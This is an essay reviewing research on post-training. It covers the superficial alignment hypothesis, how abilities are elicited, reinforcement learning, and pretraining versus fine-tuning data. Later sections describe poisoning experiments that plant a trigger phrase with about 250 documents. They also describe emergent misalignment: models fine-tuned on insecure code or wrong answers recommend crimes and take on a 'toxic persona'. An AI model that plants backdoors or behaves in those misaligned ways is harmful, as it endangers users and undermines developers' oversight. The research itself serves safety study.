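*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, by Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, tests whether a small set of examples really exhausts what fine-tuning can do. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on growing sets of examples for mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that need several steps of reasoning. Scores followed a power law,

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

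where P is the score, D the number of examples and b a constant for each model and task. Under such a law, each doubling of the data multiplies the score by the same factor, and the gains continue for as long as the law holds. Llama-3 8B reached 46.5% on GSM8K after 1,000 mathematics examples, against 14.7% after LIMA's 1,000 general ones.

The team also had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling. The number of reasoning errors tracked total mistakes almost perfectly, which the paper presents as evidence that better reasoning drove the gains. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because most wrong answers to a word problem contain a reasoning error by definition. The levelling-off of formatting errors is more informative, since it means that later gains must have come from something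 other than format.

For their last experiment, they collected 100 news events from after Llama-3's training cutoff, so the facts could not have been in its pretraining data, and fine-tuned the model on a direct question about each. On follow-up questions that required the new fact and one more step of reasoning, the base model's accuracy rose from 12% to 37%. The accuracy of a version first fine-tuned on multi-step reasoning about older material rose from 27% to 55%. Fine-tuning can evidently add knowledge, and earlier fine-tuning can make a model better at using it.

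Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, also objects that small fine-tuning sets don't bring out all the performance a model can reach. In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, he calls the superficial alignment hypothesis wrong because its supporters measured chat style, and a few thousand examples that improve style don't bring the same gains on harder tasks. But he accepts much of its claim about where abilities come from, and holds that post-training mostly extracts and amplifies behaviour that the base model already has. He cites a small open model, OLMoE, whose average score rose from 35 to 48 through better post-training while most of its pretraining stayed the same.

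Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate surface changes from deeper ones. A model's last step multiplies its internal state by a matrix, the output layer, to produce a score for every possible next token. The researchers trained a Llama-2 base model to imitate the official chat version, changing only this matrix. They counted whatever the base model gained this way as superficial.

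The new output layer reproduced all of the chat model's safety gains. On a set of harmful questions, the share of harmful responses from the 7-billion-weight model fell from 66% to zero. In mathematics, the new layer recovered only 58% of the improvement on average. The 7-billion-weight model's score rose from 3.7% to 14.0%, compared with 23.0% for the chat version. On a test question about the total price of some pastries, the base model with the new output layer set out every step as the chat model did, but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894 instead of $694.

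Vergara-Browne's team replies that superficial knowledge need not be limited to what the output layer can reach. They trained only the output layer of Olmo 3 7B, which gave neither short programs nor high scores. The layer-by-layer study of OLMo 2 by Zhao and colleagues fits this reply. Although fine-tuning changes the last layers most, an adapter confined to the middle layers scored 37.5% on GSM8K, against 28% for one spread over all layers, and adapters confined to the first or last fifth did worse. The output layer is therefore a poor place to seek mathematical gains from small changes. Still, Chen's result shows that refusals need far less change to a model than arithmetic does, at least in Llama-2.

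### What a target score leaves open

Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer the complaint that scores keep rising with more data by saying that the claim has to include a target score. A model can need only a 545-byte program to reach 72% but a much longer one to reach 95%, in which case both sides are right about different scores. This removes much of the disagreement, but it also makes the hypothesis hard to refute. If someone finds a task that needs a long program, defenders of the hypothesis can lower the target or say that a shorter program may exist.

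A small number of bits can also make more than a superficial change. A random ten-digit telephone number takes 33 bits, and a model that never saw it cannot produce it by adopting a better format. The news facts in Raghavendra's experiment would take few bits too. Program length measures only the number of bits, regardless of whether they select a style or supply a missing fact.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure aimed at this gap between eliciting an ability and teaching one. They add up the loss on each training example just before the model learns from it, then subtract what the same number of new examples would cost the finished model:

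$$\text{EDL} = (\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \dots + \ell_n) - n\,m$$

Here ℓ_i is the loss on the i-th of the n training answers, and m is the finished model's average loss on new ones. The sum is essentially the size of the compressed data in Vergara-Browne's first kind of program. Suppose the loss is 3 bits on each of the first 100 answers and 1 bit on each of the next 900, and the finished model averages 1 bit per answer on new questions. The sum is 1,200 bits, and the excess description length is 1,200 − 1,000 = 200 bits. Random answers give an excess description length near zero, because learning them doesn't help the model predict new ones.

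Developers can compute this measure from ordinary training records, unlike the length of the shortest program. *Bits That Count*, which applies the measure to several model families, reports that eliciting an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. In many cases, a single example elicited a large part of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* similarly finds that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%.

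Such results depend on the model. According to *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, fine-tuning on 29 written-out chains of reasoning brought out substantial reasoning in a 32-billion-weight Qwen model, while versions with 1.5 and 7 billion weights gained little or got worse. This would be expected if the examples drew on an ability that only the largest model had, although all three had already been through post-training.

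### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

All of the critics' experiments that reported scores used either supervised fine-tuning or finished models whose training combined several methods. The hypothesis is harder to defend for reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own solutions and might discover some that appear nowhere in its training data.

Researchers test this by giving a model many attempts at each problem. If c of n attempts succeed, the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts would succeed is

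$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

A model that solves a problem one time in ten (a pass@1 of 10%) has about a 97% chance of solving it at least once in 32 tries (its pass@32). If reinforcement learning only makes such rare successes common, it should raise pass@1 but not pass@k at large k. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) traces this test to a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, who found that base models often catch up with their trained versions when both get enough attempts.

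The widest test so far covers tasks that require a model to use tools over several turns, which seem less likely to appear in pretraining text. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 base models with their post-trained versions on three benchmarks of this kind. In 36 of the 42 comparisons, the post-trained model gained less from extra attempts than the base model did. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, post-training raised the share of tasks that Gemma 4 31B solved every time from 0 to 26%, but lowered the share it solved at least once in 128 attempts from 87.6% to 56%.

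The comparison has some weaknesses. The base models received a special prompt and more forgiving rules for calling tools, though the researchers found that the same help made the post-trained models worse. They also switched off the post-trained models' extended reasoning in the main tests. The developers have not fully disclosed how they trained these models, so nobody can attribute the loss to reinforcement learning alone. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same pattern from a single reinforcement learning run on Qwen3-14B, where pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%.

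The training method explains why this might happen. It compares each attempt with the average for its group, so the model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries will fail all of 16 attempts 98% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a model therefore gets no signal from problems that are slightly too hard for it, and that it needs outside structure, such as a graded sequence of problems, to learn to solve them.

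There is also evidence of expansion. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that applying reinforcement learning directly to unfinished pretraining checkpoints, without supervised fine-tuning first, improved both pass@1 and pass@32. The paper suggests that the usual narrowing occurs because supervised fine-tuning has already shown the model correct solutions to the same questions. However, 32 attempts is a fairly small number. In Oh's tests, the smallest Gemma base model had still not overtaken its post-trained version on WebShop after 128 attempts.

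Qu argues that what reinforcement learning adds depends on what the base model can already do. If the model sometimes produces a full solution, reinforcement learning makes that solution more common. If it can perform every component skill but never combines them, reinforcement learning may teach the combination, provided that some attempts succeed. If it lacks a component, it probably needs other training first. In experiments with three small models on artificial tasks, some that performed every component reliably still failed to improve because they never produced a complete solution. After training on a modest number of worked examples that combined the components, reinforcement learning brought large gains.

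This accounts for most of the conflicting results. It also makes "new ability" partly a matter of definition, since a base model that would find a solution once in a million tries can already produce it, but too rarely to be of practical use. What happens in much longer training runs remains an open question. The models in Oh's study had at most 35 billion weights, and Qu's were smaller, so neither study settles what reinforcement learning adds at the scale used by the leading laboratories.

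### How close a model is to an unsafe ability

Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest applying their measure to the release of open-weight models. Let T be an unsafe task. If I(T_δ; θ) is low, publishing the weights makes the task no easier. If I(T_δ; θ) is high and C(T_δ | θ) is small, the weights already hold nearly everything the task requires, and a prompt, a few examples or a small adapter would supply the rest. Refusal training may do little to change this, because it may only mask the knowledge.

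Both quantities matter, because a short program that uses the model is no evidence of added danger if the task was almost as easy without the model. But the team has no practical way to estimate C(T_δ), the length of the shortest program that does the task without any model. Evaluators can therefore bound how much a person would have to add to the model, but cannot yet calculate how much the model contributes.

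How hard the program is to find also matters. Donoway and colleagues warn that people with limited resources may be able to elicit a latent ability with very little data and computing power. But a short adapter may take a large dataset and considerable skill to produce, although anyone can copy it afterwards.

Upper bounds are also better for showing that a model is dangerous than for showing that it is safe. An evaluator who finds a 500-byte program for an unsafe task has shown that the ability is easy to obtain. If the best program found takes 6 gigabytes, the evaluator has shown much less, because a program a thousand times shorter may do the same job, as with SmolLM3's mathematics score.

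## The same good data used early and late in training

LIMA and most studies that followed it kept the base model fixed and changed the fine-tuning data. That design can show that carefully prepared examples help in fine-tuning, but not that quality matters more there than in pretraining. Comparing the two stages requires varying the data in both, which means pretraining several models from scratch. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) did this in *Front-Loading Reasoning* with four 8-billion-parameter models, each trained on a trillion tokens.

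### Four base models

The team, mostly at NVIDIA, used two collections of questions and worked answers. The large one holds 336 billion tokens of mathematics, code, science and general reasoning. Its quality is uneven, and its answers average about 550 tokens. The small one holds 1.2 million carefully chosen examples, 92% of them mathematics or code. Strong models wrote its answers, which average over 10,000 tokens.

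One base model was pretrained without either collection. For the other three, the small collection, the large one, or the two combined made up a fifth of pretraining. The team then fine-tuned the models on the different collections. The table gives average scores before and after fine-tuning on the small, high-quality collection. The tests after fine-tuning were harder, so a lower number in the last column doesn't mean a model got worse.

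| Reasoning data in pretraining | Score after pretraining | Score after high-quality fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 |
| Small, high-quality | 55.0 | 37.3 |
| Large, diverse | 64.1 | 46.7 |
| Both | 64.1 | 51.0 |

According to the paper's summary, diversity produces an 11-point gain in pretraining and quality produces a 15-point gain in fine-tuning. The 11 points are the gap between the model trained on the large collection and the one trained with no reasoning data. The large-collection model led the small-collection model by 9 points. The 15 points are the gap between the average of the three reasoning-trained models and the baseline when all of them had the same high-quality fine-tuning, so this figure measures an effect of pretraining. When Akter's team changed only the fine-tuning data, from the large collection to the small one, the average of the three models rose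 13.5 points, from 31.5 to 45.0.

On these figures, pretraining had the larger effect. With high-quality fine-tuning in every case, changing the pretraining data raised the final score by 21 points, from 29.9 to 51.0.

Neither comparison isolates quality, however. The small collection holds perhaps 12 billion tokens, so to fill a fifth of a trillion (200 billion), the model would have gone over each example around 15 times, while the large collection needed no repetition. During pretraining, the model also handled at most 8,192 tokens at a time, less than the average answer in the small collection. In fine-tuning, the small collection had the advantage. The team gives the size of a fine-tuning run as 4.8 million examples, and with equal numbers of examples, the small collection's longer answers would supply about 18 times as many tokens.

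Length alone accounts for much of the gain. The team took only the answers longer than 4,096 tokens from the large collection, about 2% of it, and used them to fine-tune the model that had pretrained on the whole collection. The model scored 42.7, compared with 32.8 after fine-tuning on the unfiltered collection. "High quality" here meant long reasoning. On IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit rules, the three reasoning-trained models did worse after high-quality fine-tuning, averaging 43.6, compared with 54.6 after fine-tuning on the large collection.

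### Whether fine-tuning can catch up

Akter and colleagues doubled the baseline's fine-tuning data to test whether more fine-tuning could make up for the lack of reasoning data in pretraining. The baseline reached 34.0, still 3.3 points below the weakest model pretrained with reasoning data. The paper reports a gain of 7.4 points from doubling, but the starting figure of 26.6 appears to be an average over several fine-tuning sets. Measured from the baseline's 29.9 on the high-quality set, the gain was about 4 points.

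The team concludes that the baseline cannot catch up through fine-tuning. Doubling the fine-tuning once is a weak test of this, since the other models had already trained on 200 billion tokens of reasoning data. The baseline also scored slightly higher in science than the weakest reasoning-trained model (40.7 against 40.0), and most of its shortfall was in code.

After reinforcement learning, the gap between the baseline and the model pretrained on both collections was 19 points. On the 2024 AIME, a hard school mathematics competition, the baseline scored 12% and the other model scored 45%. Some of this gap may come from damage to the baseline. Its score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam in many subjects, fell from 62% after pretraining to 41% at the end, while the other model's score rose from 65% to 73%. The team used different test software at the two points, so the scores are not strictly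 comparable, but that would not explain why they moved in opposite directions.

A cleaner test uses the same dataset both early and late in training. DatologyAI, a data-curation company with a commercial interest in the answer, ran this test in *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026). It used 300 million tokens from a specialised field, either chemistry, symbolic music or mathematical proofs. Some models with a billion weights were trained on this text only in fine-tuning. Others were also trained on it in pretraining, where it made up as much as 5% of 200 billion tokens, equal to about 33 passes over the text. In fine-tuning, every model could be trained on the text repeatedly for as long as that helped.

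Early exposure lowered the final loss on unseen text from the field by 0.8% to 2.0%. The differences are small, but the models without early exposure needed 1.4 to 1.75 times as many pretraining tokens to reach the same loss. The models with early exposure also forgot less general knowledge during fine-tuning. The researchers' explanation is that a model that has already learned something about the field needs less adjustment, and that the general text around each specialised document keeps the model from memorising it. They also found that when there was very little specialised text, introducing it later in pretraining worked better than repeating it from the start.

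*Physics of Language Models* (2026) supports the stronger claim about ability. In its experiments, fine-tuning could not add missing retrieval and reasoning skills unless it ran for about as long as pretraining, which makes it effectively more pretraining. In its 8-billion-weight models, even the simplest two-step reasoning without written steps began to appear only after a trillion tokens. The paper therefore recommends mixing reasoning examples into pretraining from early on.

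*Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small artificial task in which the training data included every fact on its own but only some facts inside chains of reasoning. A mixture of single facts and chains worked better than either alone. When the chains were longer, the best mixture had a larger share of single facts, because each chain used more of the training budget.

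### Adding more mediocre examples

When Akter's team doubled the amount of fine-tuning data from the large, uneven collection, the average score rose only from 32.8 to 33.0. Mathematics fell by 4.9 points, while science rose by 4.4. The paper contrasts this with adding a few high-quality examples to the long-answer set, which increased its size by 0.4%. But that raised the average by only 0.4 points, too little to be strong evidence.

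Other work supports the preference for small sets under some conditions. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared runs with the same number of training steps. A 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 model averaged 13.3% on hard mathematics and science questions after seeing 25,600 examples once, and 35.5% after seeing 1,600 examples 16 times. With 800 examples and 32 passes, the score fell to 30.1%. The examples came from the same source, so the advantage came from repetition, not better data.

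Adding mixed data can also help once there is enough of it. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026) reports that GPT-4o Mini did better when fine-tuned on 12,000 human-curated examples than on 42,000 or 62,000 from mixed sources. With 130,000 mixed examples, it scored 52.7% on a measure of correct and complete facts, just above the 51.8% it scored with the curated set.

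### A theory of small, hard sets

*Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects* (Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni, March 2026) offers a mathematical account of why the training stages favour different data. It replaces language with a problem simple enough to solve exactly. Each prompt contains pairs of inputs and outputs related by a hidden list of numbers, and a one-layer model has to work out the list.

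The inputs vary in many directions, which can stand for skills. Let p be how strongly the pretraining inputs vary in one direction, and t how strongly the test inputs do. For long prompts, pretraining multiplies what the model sees in that direction by about 1/p, and the error at test time is

$$\text{error} = \left(1 - \frac{t}{p}\right)^2$$

If pretraining covered the direction properly, p and t are equal and the error is zero. If p is 0.1 and t is 1.1, the error is (1 − 11)² = 100. Directions that pretraining covered poorly produce nearly all of the error, which is the theoretical argument for balanced, diverse pretraining data.

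Now let M be the matrix of multipliers for all directions at once. Fine-tuning on worked solutions, starting from the pretrained matrix, leads to

$$M_{\text{tuned}} = \eta\,\Omega\Phi^{+} + M_{\text{pretrained}}\,(I - \Phi\Phi^{+})$$

Here Ω holds the correct answers to the fine-tuning prompts, Φ summarises the model's input from those prompts, and Φ⁺ is a form of inverse of Φ. The constant η is the fraction of the remaining distance to the answer that each step of a worked solution covers. The product ΦΦ⁺ picks out the directions that the fine-tuning examples touch, and I − ΦΦ⁺ picks out the rest. Fine-tuning replaces the pretrained solution with a newly fitted one in the directions it touches and leaves it unchanged in the rest.

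The best examples therefore lie in the directions that pretraining neglected, and these examples are hard for the pretrained model. They also need to be diverse enough to cover all of these directions, because the error stays the same in any direction they miss.

Extra data does harm when it varies in directions the model had already learned. If the fine-tuning inputs vary in a direction with strength a, the new multiplier is about η/a. Suppose η is 0.5 and the model's original multiplier p matched the target t in some direction, with both equal to 1. A few examples that vary in that direction with a = 0.1 would change the multiplier from 1 to 5 and the error from 0 to (1 − 5)² = 16. Each additional prompt can add to the directions that fine-tuning overwrites.

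In a simulation with 400 directions, the error first fell as Javanmard's team added prompts, then rose to a peak at 400 prompts, where none of the pretrained solution remained. It then fell again, but when interference was strong it never returned to its earlier minimum. The agricultural results have a similar dip and recovery, though the cause may be different. When the fine-tuning data stayed within the neglected directions, a very large set did no lasting harm, so the theory is a reason to avoid large sets only if they disturb what the model already does well.

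For reinforcement learning, the researchers let the model take k steps and graded only the final answer. If m is the multiplier in one direction, each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − mt, so the loss in that direction is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - mt)^{2k}$$

Training starts from m = 1/p. For a skill that pretraining partly covered, with t/p = 1.5, the factor is −0.5, and eight steps shrink the error to 0.4% of its original size. Training is stable but slow because little error remains to learn from. For the neglected skill above, the factor is −10, and eight steps multiply the error by 100 million. Training then needs tiny adjustments to avoid diverging, which slows progress in every other direction too. Grading only the outcome therefore works best for skills the model already partly has, and it requires many examples and updates. Fine-tuning on worked solutions avoids the problem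 because every step has its own target.

This is very different from real reinforcement learning, where a model that always fails a task gets no signal rather than an explosive one. Both mechanisms favour tasks the model can sometimes do, but for different reasons. Javanmard and colleagues acknowledge the simplification. They also tested a small GPT-2-style network with 9.5 million weights, but on the same regression problem, so nobody has yet shown that the theory's mechanism explains Akter's results with language.

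### What quality means in pretraining

Differences in pretraining data often still affect a model after fine-tuning, even when nobody has added reasoning examples. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on nine mixtures, combining three sources of web text with three proportions of web text, code and reference works. They gave every model the same fine-tuning and compared its scores on 20 benchmarks before and after.

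A correlation of 1 would mean that scores after fine-tuning rose in a straight line with scores before it. For models with a billion weights, the average correlation was 0.59. It was 0.99 on HellaSwag, where models choose the most sensible ending to a short passage, and −0.43 on WiC, where they judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. With only nine mixtures, a single correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, so many individual results are uncertain. The overall pattern still suggests that fine-tuning models on the same data doesn't erase the effects of pretraining.

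The same study shows why "better" text is hard to define. Replacing lightly filtered web pages with pages selected for educational value raised accuracy on science questions at both model sizes. On tests of whether one sentence follows from another, the same change raised the 240-million-weight model's score by 5.0 points but lowered the larger model's by 4.4.

Developers usually select such pages with a classifier, a program that learns to tell a small trusted collection from ordinary web text. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, examined what these filters actually select. An ideal classifier gives document x the score

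$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{good}}(x)}{p_{\text{good}}(x) + p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

where the two terms are the probabilities of finding such a document in the trusted collection and on the web. Suppose the probabilities are 0.004 and 0.004 for one document, and 0.001 and 0.0001 for another. The first is four times as typical of the trusted collection, but it scores 0.5 and the second scores 0.91. The filter favours documents that are unlike the bulk of the web, even if they are not very typical of the trusted collection.

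This explains why, as the filter became stricter, models generally did better on school science questions but often became worse at predicting text from the trusted collection itself. In another test, the researchers used a filter to build a trusted set large enough to train on directly. A model trained on that set scored 50.1%. When they instead used the set as the reference for a second round of filtering and kept the top 1%, the resulting model scored 53.8%.

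Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that filters help mainly by removing bad text, and that small trusted collections are too narrow to pretrain on. Their web corpus has 32 trillion tokens, so keeping only 1% still leaves 320 billion.

How strictly to filter training text depends on how much good text is available. *InfoLaw* (2026) reports that text selected for educational value beat a random sample when a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on 30 billion tokens, and that the top 5% beat the top 20%. Its calculations favour quality for small training budgets and diversity for large ones. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) found that when high-quality text was very scarce, loosening the filter worked better than repeating the best text, and that this advantage faded as the supply grew. Both results are consistent with the idea that strict filtering helps until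 the model has to repeat the same documents too often.

### A fixed number of documents

The dilution argument held that a bad document matters less in pretraining because it makes up such a small share of the text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether this share determines the effect. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and planted a harmless but unwanted behaviour, producing gibberish after a particular phrase.

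About 250 planted documents were enough at every model size, but 100 were not. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens. If the effect had depended on the documents' share of the data, models trained on more clean text should have needed more of them. In separate fine-tuning experiments, success also depended mainly on the number of planted examples and hardly at all on the amount of clean data.

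The dilution argument fails for this kind of behaviour, though it may still hold for ordinary mistakes. A page with the wrong boiling point for water is outnumbered by thousands of correct ones. A rare phrase hardly appears in the clean text, so training on that text does little to change how the model responds to it. Souly's team also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a planted behaviour, but a developer still cannot assume that a trillion good tokens will neutralise a few hundred bad documents.

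### What "matters more" can mean

The claim that quality matters more in fine-tuning has at least four readings, and the evidence supports them to different degrees.

For useful skills, it is mostly true that each example has more effect in fine-tuning than in pretraining. In Akter's experiment, better fine-tuning data added 13.5 points with about 4.8 million examples. Adding the large collection to pretraining raised the score after fine-tuning by 17 points, but this took 200 billion tokens of short answers, or roughly 360 million examples. Each fine-tuning example was therefore about 60 times as effective. Per token, the advantage was only about threefold, because the good fine-tuning answers were so long. These are rough figures from one experiment. For planted behaviours, the results of Souly and colleagues give no reason to think that each bad example has a stronger effect in a smaller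 dataset.

The most cost-effective time to use good data depends on whether a company can afford to pretrain its own model. A company that starts from someone else's base model can't change the pretraining, but it can improve its fine-tuning data cheaply. For a company that can pretrain, *The Finetuner's Fallacy* compares a 1-billion-weight model given specialised text early in training with a fine-tuned model three times its size. The smaller model costs more to train but less to run, and its total cost becomes lower after it has processed about a trillion tokens for users.

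For final ability, the claim is probably wrong. The choice of pretraining data affected Akter's final scores more than the choice of fine-tuning data did, and both *The Finetuner's Fallacy* and *Physics of Language Models* found that what a model had missed was hard to replace in later training. Good fine-tuning data still matters a great deal for any given base model.

The claim is strongest for how a model answers, where LIMA's thousand examples had a large effect. But pretraining can shape this too, especially when the data includes questions and answers. After identical fine-tuning, Akter's baseline scored 30.6 on IFEval, and the model pretrained on both collections scored 49.8.

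Pretraining can also affect how well a trained behavior survives later training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly pretrained one-billion-parameter model and finished pretraining each on a different set of 500 million tokens. After the same supervised fine-tuning, the copies scored within about a point of each other on following instructions, refusing harmful requests and general ability. The same preference training then lowered the refusal rate by 32 points in the copy that finished on ordinary web text, but by only 24 points in the copy that finished on discussions of unsafe requests. This protective effect appeared only when the safety text came last, and it almost disappeared in a model that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens.

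## Small flaws in fine-tuning data that spread

A fine-tuning set can damage a model even on subjects that its examples don't cover. Many different changes to the weights can lower the loss on the same examples. A model fine-tuned on bad answers about car repair could learn to give bad advice about cars, to give bad advice about everything, or to behave like someone who wishes the user harm. All of these fit the examples, so the quality of a fine-tuning set depends partly on how the model generalizes from it.

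### Insecure code and harmful answers

Jan Betley and colleagues found the best-known case in early 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the answer did not mention. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck or what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers recommended crimes, praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. It differs from the loss of refusals that ordinary fine-tuning can cause, because the model gave harmful answers to harmless questions.

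Another model graded each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which kept gibberish out of the count. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports misalignment rates of 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance. The lower figure better indicates how far the behaviour spread.

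Betley's team also trained models on two control sets. The first answered the same requests with secure code, and the broad misalignment did not appear. The second kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Models trained on this set also behaved normally on the unrelated questions, so the insecure code alone could not explain the misalignment. The researchers suggested that the teaching request gives a reason for the insecure code that involves no bad intent.

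Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, later found that the teaching set could still cause some misalignment. They put the usual questions inside a request for class materials, worded like the training prompts. GPT-4.1, a newer model fine-tuned on the teaching set, then gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, but almost never when asked the questions plainly. For GPT-4o the figure was only 0.3%. The teaching request in the training data therefore removed most of the effect, but one of the two models still gave some misaligned answers when a prompt resembled that request.

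The effect also occurs outside code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight other fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Every set caused more broad misalignment than insecure code did, while correct answers to the same questions caused none. When the OpenAI team mixed good and bad examples in a set of 6,000, mild misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health answers were wrong, compared with three quarters of the examples for code.

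How strongly a model reacts varies enormously. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. If a behaviour occurred at rate r before fine-tuning and r′ afterwards, they scored the change as

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

which is the share of the remaining room for deterioration that fine-tuning used up. A rise from 60% to 76% gives 0.16/0.40 = 0.4. Averaged over all behaviours and datasets, the score ran from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to size. The researchers suspect that their training method changed too little of the Qwen model to have much effect, so it may not be immune.

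Domingues and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on the insecure-code set scored zero on average on the original eight questions, but the fine-tuning raised discrimination by 0.18 on the study's scale. The usual test can therefore miss a real change. The original fine-tuning method also seems to have much less effect on these open models than it had on GPT-4o.

### A character is easier to learn than a habit

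According to the leading explanation, a model learns during pretraining to imitate the many sorts of people who write or appear in its training text. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) argues that insecure code given without warning is more typical of a malicious or sarcastic character than of a competent assistant. Fine-tuning on such code therefore shifts the model toward those characters, and it picks up their other traits too.

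A calculation of odds shows how this could work. Let x_i be the i-th request in the fine-tuning set D, and y_i its answer. Someone trying to infer the author's character from the answers would compute

$$\frac{P(\text{malicious} \mid D)}{P(\text{helpful} \mid D)} = \frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{helpful})} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{malicious})}{P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{helpful})}$$

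Suppose the odds that the author is malicious start at one to a million, and a malicious author is twice as likely as a helpful one to write each insecure answer. After 20 examples the odds are about even, since 2²⁰ is just over a million. If the user had asked for insecure code for a lesson, both authors would be equally likely to supply it, so the odds would not change. Training does not carry out this calculation, but any change that makes the model act more like the malicious author lowers the loss on every example.

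Wang's team looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many components that each tend to respond to a recognisable theme. From 2.1 million components, they took the 1,000 whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad data and strengthened each one to test its effect. The component with the greatest effect responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the team named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Several of the other influential components respond to sarcasm.

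They also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, with reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers. It became misaligned too, and its written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona". A reward is a single number, which contains far less information than a written answer, so the model probably drew on a character it already had.

Nadaf tested whether the character exists before fine-tuning, using a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. He gave the model the same answer twice, once describing the speaker as reckless and once as careful, and recorded how the model's internal activity differed. The differences in four unrelated subjects overlapped 657 times as much as random differences would. Blocking this shared pattern throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size had no effect.

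That is strong evidence that the pattern matters, but blocking it also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn to give bad advice without taking on the character. The model also didn't reproduce the contrast that the explanation is meant to account for. It gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5–8.0% after training on the teaching set.

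Nadaf also found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects produced more misalignment than combining separately trained models could account for. This result fits the explanation better, because bad advice on four subjects is stronger evidence of a bad adviser than the same amount on one.

It is harder to show that the character is easier to learn. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) credits Soligo and colleagues with the argument that training reaches the broad solution because it is easier to find. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) varied the learning schedule in search of a narrower solution. It found no strong run that fitted the bad examples equally well and behaved better elsewhere. But the search used only one fine-tuning task, and the schedules may have missed a narrow solution. Domingues and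 colleagues describe the cause as still contested.

### Reversing the effect

In Wang's experiments, the effect was easy to reverse. Retraining the misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment to 0.1% on the test questions, and a similar number of correct health answers reduced it to 0.5%. The health answers had nothing to do with code, which supports the idea that the original fine-tuning had changed something general in the model. But the model retrained on health answers still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code.

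Two later studies make the reversal look less complete. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice, then found that just 40 safe examples sharply reduced its misalignment. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared. They tested only one base model, but their result shows that a model may respond to the length of good examples as well as to their content.

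Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on far more good data, 10,000 examples of helpful and honest chat. It then seemed normal on the plain questions. When told to format its answers as Python strings, like the code in its training data, it gave misaligned answers ten times as often, though still only 0.41% of the time.

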